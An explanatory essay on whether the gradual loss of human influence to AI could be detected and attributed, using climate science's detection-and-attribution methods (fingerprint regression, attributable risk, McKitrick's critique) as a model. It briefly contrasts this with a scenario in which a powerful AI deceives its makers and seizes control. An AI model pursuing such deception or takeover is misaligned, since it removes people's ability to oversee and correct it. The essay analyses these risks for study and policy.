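# Detecting and attributing gradual human disempowerment: a comparison with climate science

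## What gradual disempowerment claims, and why it is compared with climate change

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, with no single decisive event. In this scenario, firms, governments and individuals each hand over work because a machine does it better or more cheaply, and people as a group end up with little say over what happens to them. This does not require any AI system to rebel, unlike the better-known scenario in which a powerful system with its own goals deceives its makers and quickly seizes control.

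*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) is the fullest statement of the idea. An eleven-page version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The phrase had appeared slightly earlier in the title of an article by Eisenpress (2024), *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, published with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks.

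Duvenaud (2025), one of the paper's six co-authors, presented the argument to Guardian readers in *Will AI make us obsolete?*. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* lists four steps he proposes, the first of which is tracking AI's influence. By October 2026 the idea had reached general news in CBS News' explainer *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which quotes Kulveit and names, as a first step, indicators of how much work passes to AI.

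### The argument in steps

Economies, states and cultures currently produce, on the whole, outcomes that people want. Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the extent that it does this. (AI researchers mostly use the word for a single AI system that behaves as its designers intended.) According to Kulveit and colleagues, two things maintain this alignment, though nothing guarantees it. People control the systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which gives people implicit control even when nobody exercises it on purpose. An interview with Duvenaud by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, contains a short version of this premise: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." For example, a government that is funded by taxes on wages and fights its wars with citizens has a reason to keep those citizens alive,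 educated and reasonably cooperative, whatever its leaders think of them.

The paper claims only that a regime that relied on people left them some influence over its conduct, and that it eventually collapsed if it failed to meet their basic needs. States have still seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide while depending on people in this way.

AI competes with people in nearly every role that creates the dependence, including worker, decision-maker, artist and companion. Each replacement can make sense for whoever makes it, and those who hold back lose ground to competitors. CBS News illustrates the pressure with an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose owner likes his staff and wants to keep them. A rival installs robots and AI managers, most customers buy the cheapest hammer, and the owner must either automate too or close. A military command that expects its enemy to use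 AI to make faster decisions faces much the same pressure.

Once the systems rely less on people, both kinds of control weaken. Implicit control weakens first, almost by definition, because it consisted of that reliance. Explicit control can formally remain in place for longer. Elections may continue, but a state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Kulveit compares such a state to today's oil states, which in his view tend towards authoritarian rule because they do not depend on most of their citizens for taxes. Consumer choice is vulnerable in a similar way, because people influence firms through what they buy, and most of them get their money from wages.

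Some companies already have incentives that are bad for people. A media company, for example, may earn more from compulsive use than from satisfied use, but its human employees pursue that incentive with limited skill and some reluctance. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI systems to follow such incentives more effectively, moving outcomes further from what people want.

The losses also reinforce each other across systems, which is how *Gradual Disempowerment* answers the objection that people would notice and stop them. Suppose voters try to protect human jobs by law. The companies that gain from replacing workers can use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion, and the resulting policies increase that power further. Meanwhile, AI may give states much greater influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Relying on one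 system to protect another therefore fails if both weaken together. At the end of the process people are, in the paper's words, "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The paper classes a permanent loss of this kind as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers the irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

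The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or grow richer, but their share of influence over the economy shrinks. For example, if human incomes double while total output grows tenfold, people who started out receiving all of the output now receive a fifth of it. They can buy twice as much as before, but four fifths of what the economy produces goes to meeting demands other than theirs.

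In absolute disempowerment, people lose the means to meet their own needs. For example, AI-run businesses could outbid households for land and energy, so that people struggle to pay for food and shelter even though the economy is more productive than ever before.

Official statistics on hunger, household income and mortality would quickly show an absolute loss but not a relative one, because they could all improve during a relative loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of several routes to catastrophe, describes the same possibility, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading. It counts the loss as permanent only if people also lack any realistic means of regaining that influence.

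### What the proponents say about measurement

Because disempowerment can coincide with rising prosperity, it needs its own measure. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies would have to detect and quantify disempowerment to respond to it, and they suggest some measures for the economy, culture and politics. They also concede that this is difficult because many of the systems lack external reference points. Culture is the clearest example. An observer judging whether a culture still serves people would compare it with what people want, but people learn much of what they want from their culture. If AI-made culture changed people's tastes, they might report being as content as ever, and the comparison would show no loss.

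Other papers report the same gap. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems may decrease too subtly to detect before people have ceded their authority. It calls for a formal framework that clearly defines disempowerment, even within that one field. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations between people and AI assistants, describes earlier empirical work on AI's effect on human empowerment as limited. Its own measure concerns individuals, for example whether a user's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, so it does not show what happens to whole economies or states.

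*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, April 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, states most bluntly that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. It also calls that erosion measurable and proposes its own metrics, derived from a mathematical model of group decisions. The two statements are compatible because a metric can exist on paper for years before other researchers test it, apply it to real institutions and agree that it measures what it is meant to measure.

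In the Homeland Security News Wire interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux says that there might be no clear, dramatic moment when people lose their agency, and that the loss might feel like a convenience. Without such a moment, evidence of the loss would have to come from trends.

### Why climate change

The comparison with climate change comes from a related argument. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event ruins humanity, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions add up. She compares accumulative risks to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate in ways that may be irreversible. Her hypothesis differs from gradual disempowerment because it ends with a triggering event that brings down a society already weakened by manipulation, surveillance, insecurity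 and economic disruption, whereas in the account of Kulveit and colleagues nothing needs to collapse. The comparison still applies to gradual disempowerment because it too is a large change made up of steps that nobody would think dangerous individually.

Carbon dioxide from power stations and lorries mixes in the same atmosphere, so an instrument on a mountain can measure the combined total. A call centre that replaces its staff with software and a ministry that lets software draft its decisions may both reduce human influence, but there is no agreed unit for adding the two reductions together.

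Climate science is useful here more for its method than as an example of slow change. Over several decades, climate scientists worked out how to show that a slow, noisy system has changed, which they call detection, and how to explain why, which they call attribution. *Good Practice Guidance Paper on Detection and Attribution* (Hegerl, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues, 2010) defines both terms for authors working with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Detection means showing that a system has changed in a defined statistical sense, without giving the reason. A change counts as detected if the probability that the system's own fluctuations would produce it by chance is small, for example below 10 per cent. Attribution means estimating how much each of several causes contributed to the change, with a stated confidence.

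The same distinction applies when a patient loses weight. A a person's weight varies by a kilogram or so from day to day, so a loss of eight kilograms is well outside the normal range and counts as a detected change. Attribution means working out whether illness, diet or a new medicine caused the loss, and how much each contributed, which weighing the patient cannot show. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) likewise states that detection does not imply attribution to the assumed cause.

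An indicator is a single measured series that researchers take as a sign of something they cannot measure directly. For example, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation. Overrides are easy to count, and their frequency may indicate who really decides. An index is one number computed from several indicators or from a formal model. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for instance, combines life expectancy, schooling and income. An index is convenient to follow, but somebody has to choose what goes into it and how much each part counts.

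Applied to human control, the comparison comes down to four questions:

1. What is the measured quantity?
2. What is the baseline?
3. How do researchers tie a change to a cause?
4. Where does danger begin?

Climate scientists have units and instruments for measuring quantities such as temperature and the concentration of carbon dioxide. These quantities are also state variables, which means that they describe a system's condition at a given time and that models use them to predict its later condition. Researchers on human control have not even agreed on what to call the quantity they would measure. Kulveit and colleagues write mostly of influence, Moon and Boudreaux of agency, the paper on military AI of control, and *Who's in Charge?* of empowerment. A society could lose one of these while keeping another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency by a number between 0 and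 1, but the number depends on the chosen method of assessment, and choosing a method involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

The baseline is the state with which researchers compare the present. In studies of climate impacts it is often a counterfactual, meaning the state a system would have been in without the cause under study. ISIpedia's *IPCC definitions* quotes the IPCC's definition of an observed impact as the difference between a system's actual state and its state in the absence of climate change. The equivalent here would be the influence people would have had with no AI, or with less of it. Full human control would be the wrong baseline, since people have always delegated decisions to officials, experts and markets while keeping ways to change the rules or withdraw the authority. Human influence has also risen and fallen for reasons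 unrelated to AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that societal systems can change radically within a few years, so researchers would have to distinguish a measured decline from large ordinary fluctuations.

It is hard to tie a change to its cause in both climate science and the study of gradual disempowerment. The IPCC observed in 2007 that certainty about causes would require controlled experiments with the climate, which nobody can perform, so climate scientists had to find another standard of proof. Similarly, nobody can run a second copy of an economy without AI. If wages fall as a share of national income, the cause may be AI, trade, weaker unions, a change in tax law, or several of these together.

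Governments put numbers on dangerous warming in Paris in 2015, when they agreed to hold the rise well below 2 degrees Celsius above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5. People can dispute those limits and still agree on what they measure. Kulveit and colleagues list among their research priorities finding thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Moon and Boudreaux cite theories that people who pass such a point would no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing to reclaim their role. Kasirzadeh writes that setting critical thresholds for AI's social risks would require risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and regular updating. She leaves the specific threshold values to other work, and the other two papers give no number comparable to 2 degrees either.

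## How climate scientists detect a change and attribute it to a cause

The guidance paper by Hegerl and colleagues came out of an IPCC meeting in Geneva in September 2009 of physical climate scientists and researchers who study the effects of climate change. The two groups used some terms, such as "forcing", in different senses, and the paper defined those terms for both. Stocker, Field and colleagues published it as the core of the meeting's report, *IPCC Expert Meeting on Detection and Attribution Related to Anthropogenic Climate Change* (2010).

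### The definitions and the standard of proof

Detection establishes only that something has changed, while attribution divides the change among its causes. Researchers must detect a change in a quantity, or in a closely linked one, before they can attribute the change to any cause.

Both definitions separate external forcings from internal variability. An external forcing is a factor outside the climate system that changes the climate, such as a volcanic eruption, a variation in the sun's output or a human change to the atmosphere. Internal variability is variation that occurs without any external forcing. In El Niño years, for example, the tropical Pacific warms and temperatures rise around the world.

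Suppose a region has warmed by half a degree in thirty years, and without any outside cause a change this large would occur in 3 of every 100 thirty-year periods. That is below the 10 per cent threshold that Hegerl and colleagues give as an example, so researchers have detected a change. The cause could still be greenhouse gases, the sun or a city that has grown around the thermometers. A city that the study's design ignores is what the guidance paper calls a confounding factor, and it could lead researchers to attribute the warming to the wrong cause.

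Researchers can fail to detect a real effect. In 2007 the IPCC gave the example of global average rainfall. Greenhouse gases should make some latitudes wetter and others drier, and because these effects partly cancel, the average may hardly change. An index of human influence averaged over a whole society could hide a change in the same way if people lost influence over the economy while gaining it somewhere else. Researchers can also detect a change that didn't happen. If they tested a hundred unchanged quantities at the 10 per cent significance level, about ten would appear to have changed by chance, which is why the IPCC looks for several lines of evidence that make physical sense together.

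Because scientists can't run controlled experiments on the climate, the IPCC accepts a weaker standard of proof for attribution. The detected change must be consistent with the estimated response to a given combination of human and natural causes, and inconsistent with physically plausible explanations that leave out important parts of that combination. A warmer lower atmosphere on its own would meet only the first requirement for attributing the change to greenhouse gases, because a brighter sun would produce it too.

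### Fingerprint regression

To separate causes that act at the same time, climate scientists look for fingerprints, the patterns that each cause should leave across places, layers of the atmosphere or periods. The usual method is a variant of the "optimal fingerprinting" that Klaus Hasselmann, a German climate scientist, developed from the 1970s onwards. Cummins, Stephenson and Stott (2022), in *Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?*, describe it as a linear regression of historical observations on the output of climate models. A regression finds the mixture of given patterns that comes closest to the data:

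y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + e

Here y is the list of observed changes, with one number for each place, layer or period. Each x is the fingerprint of one cause, and each b is a scaling factor that measures how strongly that fingerprint appears in the observations. The remainder, e, is noise, mostly internal variability.

The fingerprints come from climate models, because nobody can observe a world in which only one cause acted. Researchers simulate the past century with, for example, only the rise in greenhouse gases, then with only changes in the sun and volcanic eruptions. Each run has random fluctuations, so they average several runs with the same cause to show its effect more clearly.

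Researchers also use models to estimate the noise. The thermometer record is too short to show how much the climate varies on its own over several decades, and it already contains the effects they want to measure. So they use control runs, long simulations in which no outside cause changes. A 1,000-year control run gives twenty separate fifty-year periods, and the differences between them indicate the size of that variation.

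The regression then gives less weight to noisy measurements. Suppose a single cause should warm two places by one degree each. The first has warmed by 1.0 degree with a noise of 0.1, and the second by 0.4 with a noise of 0.3. A plain average gives a scaling factor of 0.7. Weighting each place by one over the square of its noise makes the first count nine times as much, and the scaling factor becomes 0.94. Noise in neighbouring places is also correlated, so the full method uses a covariance matrix, C, which records how the noise in each measurement varies with the noise in every other. The estimate is b = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y, where the columns of X are the fingerprints. The "optimal" in the method's name refers to this weighting, which helps only moderately. *Detecting Greenhouse-Gas-Induced Climate Change with an Optimal Fingerprint Method*, an early application, reports that it raised the signal-to-noise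 ratio by 10 to 30 per cent in most cases.

Each scaling factor has an uncertainty range. If the range excludes zero, researchers have detected that cause's fingerprint. If it also includes one, the size of the observed response is consistent with the model's prediction. A factor of 0.5 would mean that the observed pattern is half as strong as the model predicts.

Finally, researchers check the residuals, the part of the observations that the fitted fingerprints do not explain. Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, introduced a test for this because any climate model is likely to vary too little on small spatial scales, which makes ordinary fluctuations look significant. If the residuals are much larger than expected from the control runs, either the noise estimate is too small or the regression lacks an important cause. In their own analysis,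 they detected the influence of greenhouse gases with high confidence, but the combined influence of sulphate pollution and ozone loss was less clear.

### A worked example

One thermometer measures the temperature change in the lower atmosphere, and another measures it in the upper atmosphere. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the upper atmosphere, while a stronger sun warms both.

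| Layer | Greenhouse fingerprint | Solar fingerprint | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower atmosphere | +1 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Upper atmosphere | −1 | +1 | −0.6 |

Write g for the greenhouse scaling factor and s for the solar one. The two rows give two equations:

g + s = 0.8

−g + s = −0.6

Adding them gives 2s = 0.2, so s is 0.1. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2g = 1.4, so g is 0.7.

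Suppose the noise in each layer is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.1. Each scaling factor is half the sum or half the difference of the two measurements, so its standard deviation is about 0.07. A 95 per cent range extends about two standard deviations, or 0.14, on either side of the estimate. The range for the greenhouse factor is 0.56 to 0.84, which excludes zero, and the range for the solar factor is −0.04 to 0.24, which includes it. Only the greenhouse influence counts as detected. The sun may have contributed a little, but noise alone could produce a solar factor of this size.

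The range for greenhouse gases also excludes one, so the model predicts the right pattern but too strong a response. The IPCC advises caution with such results because they may reflect a weakness in the model or a missing cause.

This example has two unknowns and only two measurements, so the fit is exact and leaves no residual to check. A third thermometer would provide one. If it stood in a middle layer where greenhouse gases had no effect and the sun had an effect of +1, the fitted factors would predict a change of 0.1. A measured change of 0.15 would be unremarkable, but one of 0.9 would mean something important was missing from the model.

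The result is precise because the fingerprints differ so much. Suppose greenhouse gases warmed the lower layer by 1 and the upper layer by 0.8, while the sun still warmed both by 1. With the same thermometers and noise, the uncertainty in the greenhouse factor would grow from 0.14 to 1.4. Researchers might still see clearly that both layers had warmed, but they could no longer tell which cause was responsible. The IPCC calls this a considerable challenge in practice, because different forcings can produce similar large-scale patterns. Separating AI from trade or weaker unions as a cause of falling wages would likewise require a pattern that the other causes do not share.

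### Chains of causes

Temperature is close to the start of the causal chain, and many quantities of interest are further along it. Hegerl and colleagues distinguish several ways to attribute changes in these later quantities. In one, single-step attribution, researchers directly model how the final quantity responds to the external forcing. Hegerl and colleagues give the example of a 2004 study of Canadian forest fires by Gillett and colleagues, who first measured how the area burnt varied from year to year with the temperature of the fire season. Gillett's team used that relationship to convert simulated human-caused warming into an expected change in burnt area, compared it with the record, and detected a human influence.

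Hegerl and colleagues explain how the study dealt with other possible explanations for the increase in burnt area. Better reporting could not easily account for it, because most of the increase came after satellites had begun monitoring the forests. Careless campers were also an unlikely explanation, since lightning causes about 85 per cent of the area burnt. Firefighting had increased over the period, which should have reduced the burnt area. These arguments came from knowledge of how fires start and how people record them, not from the regression.

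Multi-step attribution divides a causal chain into links and assesses each one separately. For coral reefs, one link is the effect of carbon dioxide in the air on seawater chemistry, which is supported by well-established physics and chemistry and confirmed by field measurements. The next is the effect of seawater chemistry on the growth of coral skeletons, which is supported by a series of experiments. Hegerl and colleagues recommend stating a level of confidence for each link, and they warn that confidence in the whole chain will generally be no higher than confidence in its weakest link. An argument that people lose wages because of AI use, and lose political influence as a result, has at least two links, so even excellent data on wages could not make up for poor evidence on political influence.

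They also describe a method that combines large numbers of results from many systems, and another that links an effect to a change in climate without addressing what caused that change. Researchers use the second method to study climate impacts on human societies, among other things.

### Attributing a single event

After a flood or heatwave, people usually want to know whether climate change caused it. Since such events also happened before industrialisation, climate scientists ask how much the probability has changed. They estimate p₁, the yearly probability of an event at least this severe in the present climate, and p₀, its probability in a climate without human influence. They can do so by running a model many times under each set of conditions and counting how often the event occurs. The fraction of attributable risk is then

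FAR = 1 − p₀/p₁

If the yearly probability of a heatwave would be 1 in 100 without human influence and is now 1 in 20, the fraction of the present risk due to human influence is 1 − 0.01/0.05, or 0.8. Over a century, one would expect five such heatwaves instead of one, but one cannot tell from this calculation which of the five would have happened anyway.

Nobody can observe p₀, and the fraction depends heavily on it. The fraction would fall to 0.6 if p₀ were 1 in 50 and rise to 0.9 if it were 1 in 200. For rare events even p₁ is uncertain, because the record contains so few of them. In such cases, Hegerl and colleagues allow researchers to infer a change in the odds indirectly. For example, researchers who cannot detect a change in the number of rare heatwaves can rely on a detected rise in average temperature, if the two are tightly linked.

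The choice of event can also bias a study, as the IPCC discussed in 2007 with the example of drought in the Sahel. People ask what caused a drought because it was unusual. If researchers then use the same observations to test whether it was unusual, they are testing for the feature that made them choose it. The same bias would affect a study of human control that began with the most striking case of a government handing decisions to software.

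### How much of the present warming is human-caused

An international team updates the IPCC's main figures every year. The latest edition, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the decade from 2016 to 2025 was 1.26 °C warmer than the average for 1850 to 1900, which stands in for the pre-industrial climate. It attributes 1.24 °C of this to human activity, with a likely range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. For the single year 2025, it puts human-caused warming at 1.37 °C, with a range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C, rising by an estimated 0.27 °C per decade.

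The top of the range for the decade exceeds the warming that thermometers recorded. This is possible because natural influences can cool the planet and offset some of the human contribution. Some human influences also have a cooling effect. Greenhouse gases alone account for more than 1.5 °C of warming over the decade, but other human influences, mainly the particles in air pollution, offset part of it.

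Attribution also removes much of the year-to-year noise. Human-caused warming did not fall between 2024 and 2025, even though the observed temperature dropped from 1.51 °C above the baseline to 1.39 °C. Forster and colleagues estimate that 2024 was 0.15 °C warmer than human influence alone would have made it, and that 2025 was close to the expected level. Someone who looked only at observed temperatures might have concluded that the problem was easing.

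The estimates combine three methods. The Global Warming Index uses observed temperatures and estimates of how strongly each forcing heats or cools the planet. Regularised optimal fingerprinting was developed from the regression described above. Kriging for climate change starts from the range of warming that climate models simulate and narrows it with observations. Forster and colleagues average the three central values to get the best estimate. Their published range is the narrowest that contains all three methods' ranges and has its ends at whole tenths of a degree. For example, if the lowest lower bound were 1.04 and the highest upper bound 1.46, the published range would be 1.0 to 1.5.

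Each method's own range covers 90 per cent of its probability, but Forster and colleagues call the combined range only "likely", which in IPCC usage means a probability of at least two in three. In 2007 the IPCC also stated less confidence than the statistics indicated, to allow for uncertainties that no single study could capture, and it acknowledged that the final assessment required expert judgement.

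The three methods agree less closely on the rate of warming than on its amount. Fingerprinting gives a higher rate than the other two because, Forster and colleagues explain, there are too few model runs to average out all the random variation in the human fingerprint. The estimated amount also depends slightly on method and data. When Forster and colleagues recalculated human-caused warming for 2017 with current methods and data, the result was about 0.1 °C higher than the IPCC's 2018 figure. All three methods use the same temperature record, and two use the same collection of model simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among fully independent methods would be. Still, a flaw in the fingerprint regression alone would not affect the other two estimates.

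### McKitrick's criticism and the replies

In August 2021 *Climate Dynamics* published a comment by Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist, on Allen and Tett's 1999 paper. Allen and Tett had claimed that their method met the conditions of the Gauss–Markov theorem, under which a regression gives estimates that are correct on average and as precise as possible. McKitrick's main objection was that they had omitted one condition, that the noise must average zero whatever the fingerprints look like. A regression breaks this condition if it leaves out a real cause whose pattern resembles that of a cause it includes.

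In the worked example, suppose a cause missing from the regression had added 0.2 degrees to the lower layer and taken 0.2 from the upper one. The true greenhouse factor would then be 0.5, but the regression would still give 0.7, with the same narrow uncertainty range.

McKitrick also objected to taking the noise from climate models. He argued that a researcher testing whether greenhouse gases have no effect should not rely on a model that assumes they have a large one. He added that Allen and Tett had never stated precisely what their residual test examines or proved how its results should be distributed, and that passing it therefore offers little reassurance. He listed six conditions that someone would have to prove before the method could be considered valid.

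These objections show that the method lacked a proof, not that its results are wrong. McKitrick (2021) went further in public, calling the results "unreliable and largely meaningless" in *The IPCC's attribution methodology is fundamentally flawed*. The comment itself supports only the narrower conclusion that nobody had ruled out bias.

Allen and Tett responded briefly. *How the IPCC Sees What Isn't There*, from the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group critical of mainstream climate policy, introduced a further exchange with invited comments. According to The Epoch Times (2021), an American newspaper, Allen said that McKitrick had greatly overstated the importance of the residual test. The French attribution researcher Aurélien Ribes told the newspaper that he did not expect a very large effect on attribution results and called the findings on global temperature "very robust".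 Richard Tol, an economist at the University of Sussex, agreed with much of McKitrick's criticism.

Another defence was that a later method by Allen and Stott had replaced the 1999 one. McKitrick (2023), in *Climate attribution method overstates "fingerprints" of external forcing*, replies that the newer method kept the same faulty theory. He adds that Allen and Tett had still not submitted a formal reply to the journal more than two years after his comment.

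The most detailed published answer came from a group of statisticians led by Hanyue Chen, also in *Climate Dynamics*. They concluded that the method withstands much of the criticism if the control runs are independent of the observations and give a sound estimate of the noise. If the noise estimate is poor, the scaling factors are still correct on average under ordinary conditions, but they lose the extra precision that justifies the word "optimal". The group also found the residual test valid for the narrower purpose of checking whether simulated and observed variability agree. Their findings address McKitrick's objection to model-based noise better than his objection about missing causes, which improving the noise estimate cannot resolve. To address missing causes, researchers have to include other plausible causes in the regression, as the IPCC recommended in 2007 for the sun.

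McKitrick's later criticism concerns errors in the fingerprints. An average of a few model runs still contains some random variation, which tends to make ordinary regression underestimate the scaling factors. An appendix to the IPCC's 2007 report recommends a technique called total least squares to correct for this, but McKitrick argues that it often overcorrects. He applied both techniques to artificial data and found that total least squares could produce a large estimate of the greenhouse effect where he had put none. The problem worsened as the correlation between the human and natural fingerprints became more negative. That correlation averaged −0.6 in the model data he examined. Two climate journals rejected the paper before *Environmetrics*, a statistics journal, accepted it. He says the climate journals' referees insisted that researchers know the ratio of errors the technique depends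 on, a claim he disputes.

McKitrick's own simulations limit how much the bias he describes can explain. In them, ordinary regression was correct on average when the true effect was zero, and its estimates were too low when the effect was positive. If an ordinary regression that includes all the relevant causes still finds a clear greenhouse influence, that bias cannot be the explanation. Repeating an analysis with ordinary regression is therefore a simple check, and McKitrick suggests it would be the better choice in many cases.

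Cummins and colleagues examined a different risk, that two series can appear closely related only because both rise over time, as the price of bread and the number of mobile phones might. They concluded that the fingerprint results for global average temperature very likely do not arise this way. The risk would be at least as great in a study that compared the spread of AI with a declining measure of human influence, since both would be trends over a few years.

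Specialists in the method have accepted part of the criticism. *Optimal Fingerprinting with Estimating Equations* states that the usual estimates are less precise than researchers believed, and that the reported uncertainties are too small, because the noise matrix is hard to estimate. For 100 locations, the matrix contains 5,050 different numbers, but a 1,000-year control run supplies only twenty separate fifty-year periods from which to estimate them. A common remedy, described in course notes from Harvard, is to blend the rough estimate with a simpler, more stable matrix. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a new weighting method in *Improved Optimal Fingerprinting Based on Estimating Equations* and again found a human effect on global warming.

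Climate models also differ in how much the climate varies by itself, which is called internal variability. Sippel and colleagues (2021) found that in some models, the observed warming trend is far outside the range that internal variability could produce. In the most variable models, the trend is only about twice the standard deviation of internal variability, so internal variability remains a highly unlikely but not entirely implausible explanation for a substantial part of the warming. Confidence in attribution therefore depends on which models simulate internal variability realistically, and better regression formulas cannot determine that.

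The dispute has since become part of American climate politics. Christy, Curry, McKitrick and two colleagues wrote a report to the US energy secretary, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* (2025), which includes a section on optimal fingerprinting. Dessler and Kopp, in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (2025), advise the Department of Energy to use the IPCC's assessments and the US National Climate Assessment instead.

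Some limits of fingerprinting come more from physics than from statistics. *Improving Optimal Fingerprinting Methods Requires a Viewpoint beyond Statistical Science* (2024) examines three assumptions behind the regression: that the response to a cause is proportional to its strength, that the effects of different causes add together, and that internal variability stays the same as the climate changes. These assumptions have worked well enough for global temperature to produce successful results. They would be harder to defend for people's influence over society, because Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of influence in the economy to worsen losses in politics and culture, and effects that amplify one another can't simply be summed.

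## What makes a quantity a state variable

Fingerprint regression starts from a list of observed changes, and its results can only be as good as those observations. In climate science they are changes in state variables, which together must describe a system fully enough for a law or model to predict its later condition:

x(t + 1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the list of state variables at time t, u(t) is whatever acts on the system from outside, and f is the law or model. The state variables must capture everything about the past that affects the system's future. For example, someone who knows how much water is in a bath, and how fast the tap and the drain are running, can work out the level a minute later without knowing when anyone turned on the tap.

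The climate system stores heat in much the same way. The Earth's energy imbalance is the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. Forster and colleagues estimate that it averaged 1.12 watts per square metre from 2013 to 2025. Over the planet's whole surface, that adds about 1.8 × 10²² joules a year, about 90% of which goes into the ocean. The heat content at the end of each year is the heat content at the start plus the energy added during the year.

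The equivalent for human control would be a number that researchers could combine with facts such as the spread of AI to calculate how much control people would have a year later.

### What the climate quantities have

The definition of a state variable requires only the law f. Carbon dioxide concentration, ocean heat content and temperature also have units, independent instruments that agree, and values that do not depend on anyone's opinion. People trust the measurements because of these additional properties.

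Carbon dioxide is measured in parts per million, the number of its molecules in every million molecules of air. Forster and colleagues give the 2025 average as 425.6, with an uncertainty of 0.4. Even this number depends partly on convention, because laboratories calibrate their instruments against an agreed reference scale. Readings on the current scale are about 0.18 parts per million higher than on the one it replaced, so scientists convert older values to avoid mistaking the change of scale for a change in the air.

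Independent measurements of carbon dioxide agree closely. An Australian network finds increases since 2019 consistent with those in the American data. Scientists can track heat by measuring ocean temperature at many depths, or by using satellites to measure the energy imbalance, which is the difference between incoming and outgoing radiation. From 2001 to 2025, ocean measurements show the imbalance growing by 0.30 ± 0.1 watts per square metre per decade, and satellites show 0.44 ± 0.13. The ranges overlap only slightly. The two methods are also not fully independent, because the satellite team sets the overall level of its series with an estimate of ocean heat uptake. Their agreement is therefore better evidence about changes in the imbalance than about its size.

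Known physics links these quantities to their causes and effects. The carbon dioxide added since 1750 now exerts a forcing of about 2.37 watts per square metre. The trapped heat expands seawater and melts ice on land, which raises sea level. IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing for policymakers, reports that sea level rose by 1.69 millimetres a year between 1976 and 1995 and by 3.67 between 2006 and 2025. The briefing calls the energy imbalance the closest thing to a "master gauge" of climate change.

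Finally, two chemists who disagree about climate policy will get the same concentration from the same flask of air.

Human control currently has none of these properties. It has no agreed unit and no independent instruments. If one team counted how often officials override software, another surveyed the officials, and their results disagreed, we could not tell which team was wrong, because nobody has established that both were measuring the same thing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence falls as dependence on people falls, but they give no equation for how far or how fast. Moon and Boudreaux give equations for decisions within a group, but these are far from a law for a whole society. The value of any present measure also depends on its maker's view of which kinds of influence matter.

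### Global temperature as a constructed average

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because no thermometer measures the temperature of the Earth. Most land stations report a daily average that is the midpoint between the day's highest and lowest readings. Researchers average these over a month and subtract the station's mean for a thirty-year reference period. The result, called an anomaly, shows how much warmer or colder the place was than in the reference period. Using anomalies keeps the closure of a cold mountain station from looking like warming. Researchers then adjust for changes of site and equipment and average the stations within boxes of latitude and longitude. They also add sea temperatures, many of which sailors measured in buckets of seawater or in the water that cooled a ship's engine. Forster and colleagues average four such datasets to get their figure of 1.39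 °C for 2025, with an uncertainty of 0.13 °C.

Using 1850–1900 to represent the pre-industrial climate is also a convention. The climate had probably warmed slightly in the century before, and a different baseline would shift every value by the same amount. The decade to 2025 was 1.26 °C warmer than 1850–1900 but only 0.32 °C warmer than 2006–2015. The baseline therefore affects how close the world appears to be to a limit such as 1.5 °C, but not whether the world is warming.

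Before he criticized fingerprinting, McKitrick had argued with Essex and Andresen, in *Does a Global Temperature Exist?* (2006), that a global temperature has no physical meaning. Physicists distinguish extensive quantities, such as mass and energy, which add up when two systems are combined, from intensive ones, such as temperature and pressure, which do not. Two identical cups of coffee contain twice the energy of one but are not twice as hot. In thermodynamics, the extensive variables fix a system's state. Essex and colleagues say that a sum of temperatures is physically meaningless, and that dividing it by the number of thermometers doesn't make it meaningful. They compare the resulting average to the average of the telephone numbers in a directory.

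They add that there are infinitely many ways to average, and that physics gives no reason to prefer one. Their example is a glass of ice water at 2 °C and a cup of coffee at 33 °C, standing in a room at 20 °C. The water warms while the coffee cools. Whether the pair as a whole has warmed seems to depend on the formula, as the Celsius columns show:

| Way of averaging | Start, °C | End, °C | Start, kelvin | End, kelvin |
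|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 3.8 | 20 | 289.8 | 293.2 |
| Simple mean | 17.5 | 20 | 290.7 | 293.2 |
| Root mean square | 23.4 | 20 | 291.1 | 293.2 |
| Fourth-power mean | 27.7 | 20 | 291.9 | 293.2 |

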